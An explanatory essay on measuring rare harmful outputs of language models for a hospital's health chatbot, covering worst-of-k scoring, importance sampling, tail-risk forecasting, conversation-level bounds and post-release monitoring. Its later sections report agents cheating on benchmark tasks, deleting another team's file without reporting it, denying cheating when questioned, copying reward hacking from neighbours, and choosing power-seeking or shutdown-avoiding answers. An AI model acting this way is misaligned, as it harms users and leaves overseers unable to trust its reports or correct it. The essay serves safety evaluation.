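Worst-of-*k* scoring samples *k* answers to each question and keeps only the lowest score. OpenAI used it in 2025 for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, and still runs the benchmark on new models such as GPT-6 Astra. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applied it to 74 dental cases. The researchers had a model answer each case ten times, took the lowest score from random subsets of those answers, and averaged the lowest scores over all the cases.

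How far the score falls as *k* grows shows how consistent a model is. In *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, one version of the small model Qwen3.5-9B got 70% of competition mathematics problems right on an average attempt. When 16 sampled answers all had to be right, its score fell to 44%. If every attempt at every problem had the same 70% chance of success, 16 in a row would be right less than 1% of the time. The model's mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain problems, so developers know where to look.

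Worst-of-*k* is a poor way to find very rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 to a particular question is harmful, ten samples will miss it 99% of the time. The score is also an average over questions. If a model's worst answer scores 10 on 73 of 74 dental cases and 0 on the other, its worst-of-ten score is 9.9, so a hospital should look at the worst answers as well as the score. *CARM* adds that the score doesn't measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar questions or attacks, since every sample answers the same question.

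### Sampling where failures are likely

A random sample of patients' questions consists mostly of easy ones. The hospital could instead test a larger share of risky questions, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Suppose 1% of real questions describe an emergency. The hospital tests 2,000 emergency questions and 2,000 routine ones, and finds harmful answers to 40 of the emergency questions (2%) and none of the routine ones. Emergencies then contribute about 200 harmful answers per million real questions (1% × 2%). A random sample of 4,000 questions would have included only about 40 emergencies and probably produced at most one harmful answer.

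The total is still uncertain, because finding no failures in 2,000 tests of routine questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%, which could add nearly 1,500 harmful answers per million. Focusing tests on risky cases gives a precise estimate for those cases, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about questions that nobody thought were dangerous.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's possible answers to a single question. They first build an unsafe version of the model by measuring how the original's internal activity differs between safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference while the model runs, which makes harmful answers more likely. They can keep the unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by having the unsafe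 version write only the start of each answer.

They then sample *k* answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful one a weight, which is how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge labels answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them than the model that wrote them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would require about 10,000 answers on average to find one harmful answer.

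Angell and colleagues tested this method, called importance sampling, on five small open models and 313 openly harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for estimating how often models respond to innocent but leading questions with flattery or invented facts. These questions are closer to ordinary use, but the researchers used only 20 for each behavior.

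The check doesn't cover the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. They estimate that one model, Phi-4, would respond harmfully to one request five times in a trillion, a rate too low to confirm by ordinary sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital that uses a commercial model would have to ask the supplier to run it.

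Their most useful finding for the hospital may be how much the wording of a question affects the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. In one case, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving one rose from about one in a million to 19%. That was the worst of the 25 versions, so it isn't typical, but patients also word the same question in many ways. Testing one wording thousands of times could miss the problem.

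### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave over many questions from a test with far fewer. They estimate each question's probability of producing a harmful answer, so they can learn about the risk even when every answer in the test was safe. A question that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time is a warning sign, even if the model answered it safely in the test.

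The riskiest question in a large set will usually be worse than the riskiest in a small one. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of harm that only one question in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a regular pattern:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

They estimate the constants *C* and *β* from the ten riskiest questions in the test, then apply the formula to a larger *n*. Suppose *Q* is 0.1% for 100 questions and 1% for 1,000. The left side of the equation then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in *n*, *Q* will be 4.6% for 10,000 questions and 26% for a million.

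Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024, using questions that another model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low, making the models look safer than they were, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

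A factor of ten is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Forecasts of the chance that at least one answer would be harmful were typically off by a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test questions. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so they missed other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key ingredient also gave good forecasts.

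In a test closer to ordinary use, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for assisting people in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the model was to choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error for the riskiest instructions was five percentage points. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not reliably predict what it does in a real job.

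All these forecasts assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. If patients with rare diseases start using the hospital's system only after it becomes popular, the formula can't predict their results from earlier patients' questions. The formula is probably most useful for a system already running, where developers can use last month's questions to estimate the risk in a year of similar ones.

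### Harm over a whole conversation

Small risks add up over a conversation. If a patient receives ten answers and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 1%. In practice the answers aren't independent, because an early mistake about a symptom may carry over into later answers.

*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a method for statistically bounding the risk of catastrophic responses over whole conversations. The researchers build a network of prompts, linking those with related meanings. They generate sequences of prompts by picking prompts independently, by following links, or by choosing each next prompt to move closer to a harmful goal. They run each sequence on a model, have a judge label the responses, and calculate a confidence interval for the rate of catastrophic conversations. For example, if 10 of 100 conversations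 were catastrophic, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 18%.

The interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which remains valid for small samples and rare events. Among the models from 2025 that the researchers tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were the safest. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval's lower bound exceeded 70% in one kind of cybercrime conversation.

These figures describe attackers, not patients. The bound applies only to conversations generated from the network and doesn't account for the judge's errors. The hospital could build a network from its patients' real questions, but it would still have to predict how patients respond to each answer. The simulated patients in the *Nature Medicine* trial behaved quite differently from real people, so a precise bound from simulated conversations could still be wrong for real ones.

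### Measured failure rates

Published rates of harmful or improper behaviour are often far higher than 0.1%. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that a study in *Nature* found safety gaps in 17% of the agent's summaries. In an older study that Reiter describes, experts considered 15% of ChatGPT's replies to people struggling with their diet inappropriate or unsafe. Few of the replies were factually wrong. One person wrote that they ate badly when stressed because it made them feel better, and ChatGPT suggested making healthier choices from tomorrow. The experts thought this could make the person feel worse, which a check for factual errors would miss.

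The most current figures for agents come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

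OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest of the 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Models with the same average can behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that kind of task.

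These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in real use, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible and worth measuring. If one in 1,000 real tasks were like these scenarios, and Fable 5.2 never cheated in the others, it would cheat in about 0.004% of all tasks. If one in ten were, the rate would be 0.4%. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models. A gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% probably means the models also differ in real use. Smaller gaps may not, partly because some models may recognise that they are being tested.

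Other studies show how much the rate depends on the setting. AISI ran five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them sometimes tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4 (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, while an earlier NIST audit found it in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark.

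Part of that difference comes from using different denominators. Models passed 41.5% of Kouremetis's tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all runs, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. Instructions also matter, since strict warnings against cheating reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

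An agent's neighbours can change the rate even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in a large network, 44% of agents with a neighbour that had cheated also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests one agent alone and then deploys a team of them could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

### Monitoring after release

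The rate of harmful outputs in real use can only be measured by monitoring systems after deployment. Reiter wants this monitoring done but has questioned whether companies and users will do it. They can draw on samples of the system's logs, user reports, and public incident databases.

A random sample of logs has the advantage of a known denominator. If doctors read 3,000 of the hospital's million answers and find three harmful ones, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.3%. Reading about 1,000 answers to find each harmful one is slow, so a model judge could screen all the answers first. Suppose the judge catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of the million answers are harmful, it would flag 700 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. Doctors would then find about one harmful answer in every 15 flagged answers they read.

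They should also read some of the answers the judge passed, since 300 harmful ones would remain among them. Asking the system whether it did anything wrong is no substitute for this, because the models in AISI's tests often didn't admit to cheating when questioned afterwards, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Logs don't record what happened after a conversation, so a doctor reading them may not be able to tell whether a patient followed bad advice or whether reassuring advice turned out to be wrong. The hospital could check by linking conversations to medical records, but this would increase the risk to privacy. Patients tell such a system about drug use, pregnancy and suicidal thoughts, and some may stop if they know that staff read a sample of the conversations. Removing names helps, but ages, rare illnesses and dates can still identify people. Removing those details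 as well may leave too little for a doctor to judge the advice.

User reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but most harm probably goes unreported. Patients can't report advice they don't know is wrong, and those who become seriously ill may not be able to report anything. If the hospital receives 50 reports, users may have reported all of 50 harmful answers or 5% of 1,000. A sudden rise in reports could come from more harm, more users or a local newspaper story that prompted people to report.

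Another problem with public collections is that nobody knows the total amount of use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of misbehaving AI agents that users described on websites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the events. A language model sorted the reports and rated 121 of them (3.4%) severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance, so 3.4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all failures that are severe. The collection is more useful as a list of things to test.

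Better reporting could reveal harms that testing before release misses, as it does in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues note that health providers, patients and manufacturers have to report suspected harms from drugs, because many side effects are nearly impossible to predict before release. Reports to an American vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Reports about medical devices that failed more often for some racial groups led to new guidance on whom to include in pre-release trials.

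For a vaccine, health services also know roughly how many people received it, so they can calculate a minimum rate from the reports. AI companies know how many conversations their systems have, and could publish that number alongside the incidents. The hospital can do the same for its own system. It should also decide in advance how many harmful answers would make it switch the system off, because monitoring can be slow to find them. If the system gives 1,000 answers a day, 0.1% of them are harmful, and doctors read 100 a day at random, they will take ten days on average to find the first harmful one. By then about ten patients will have received harmful advice.
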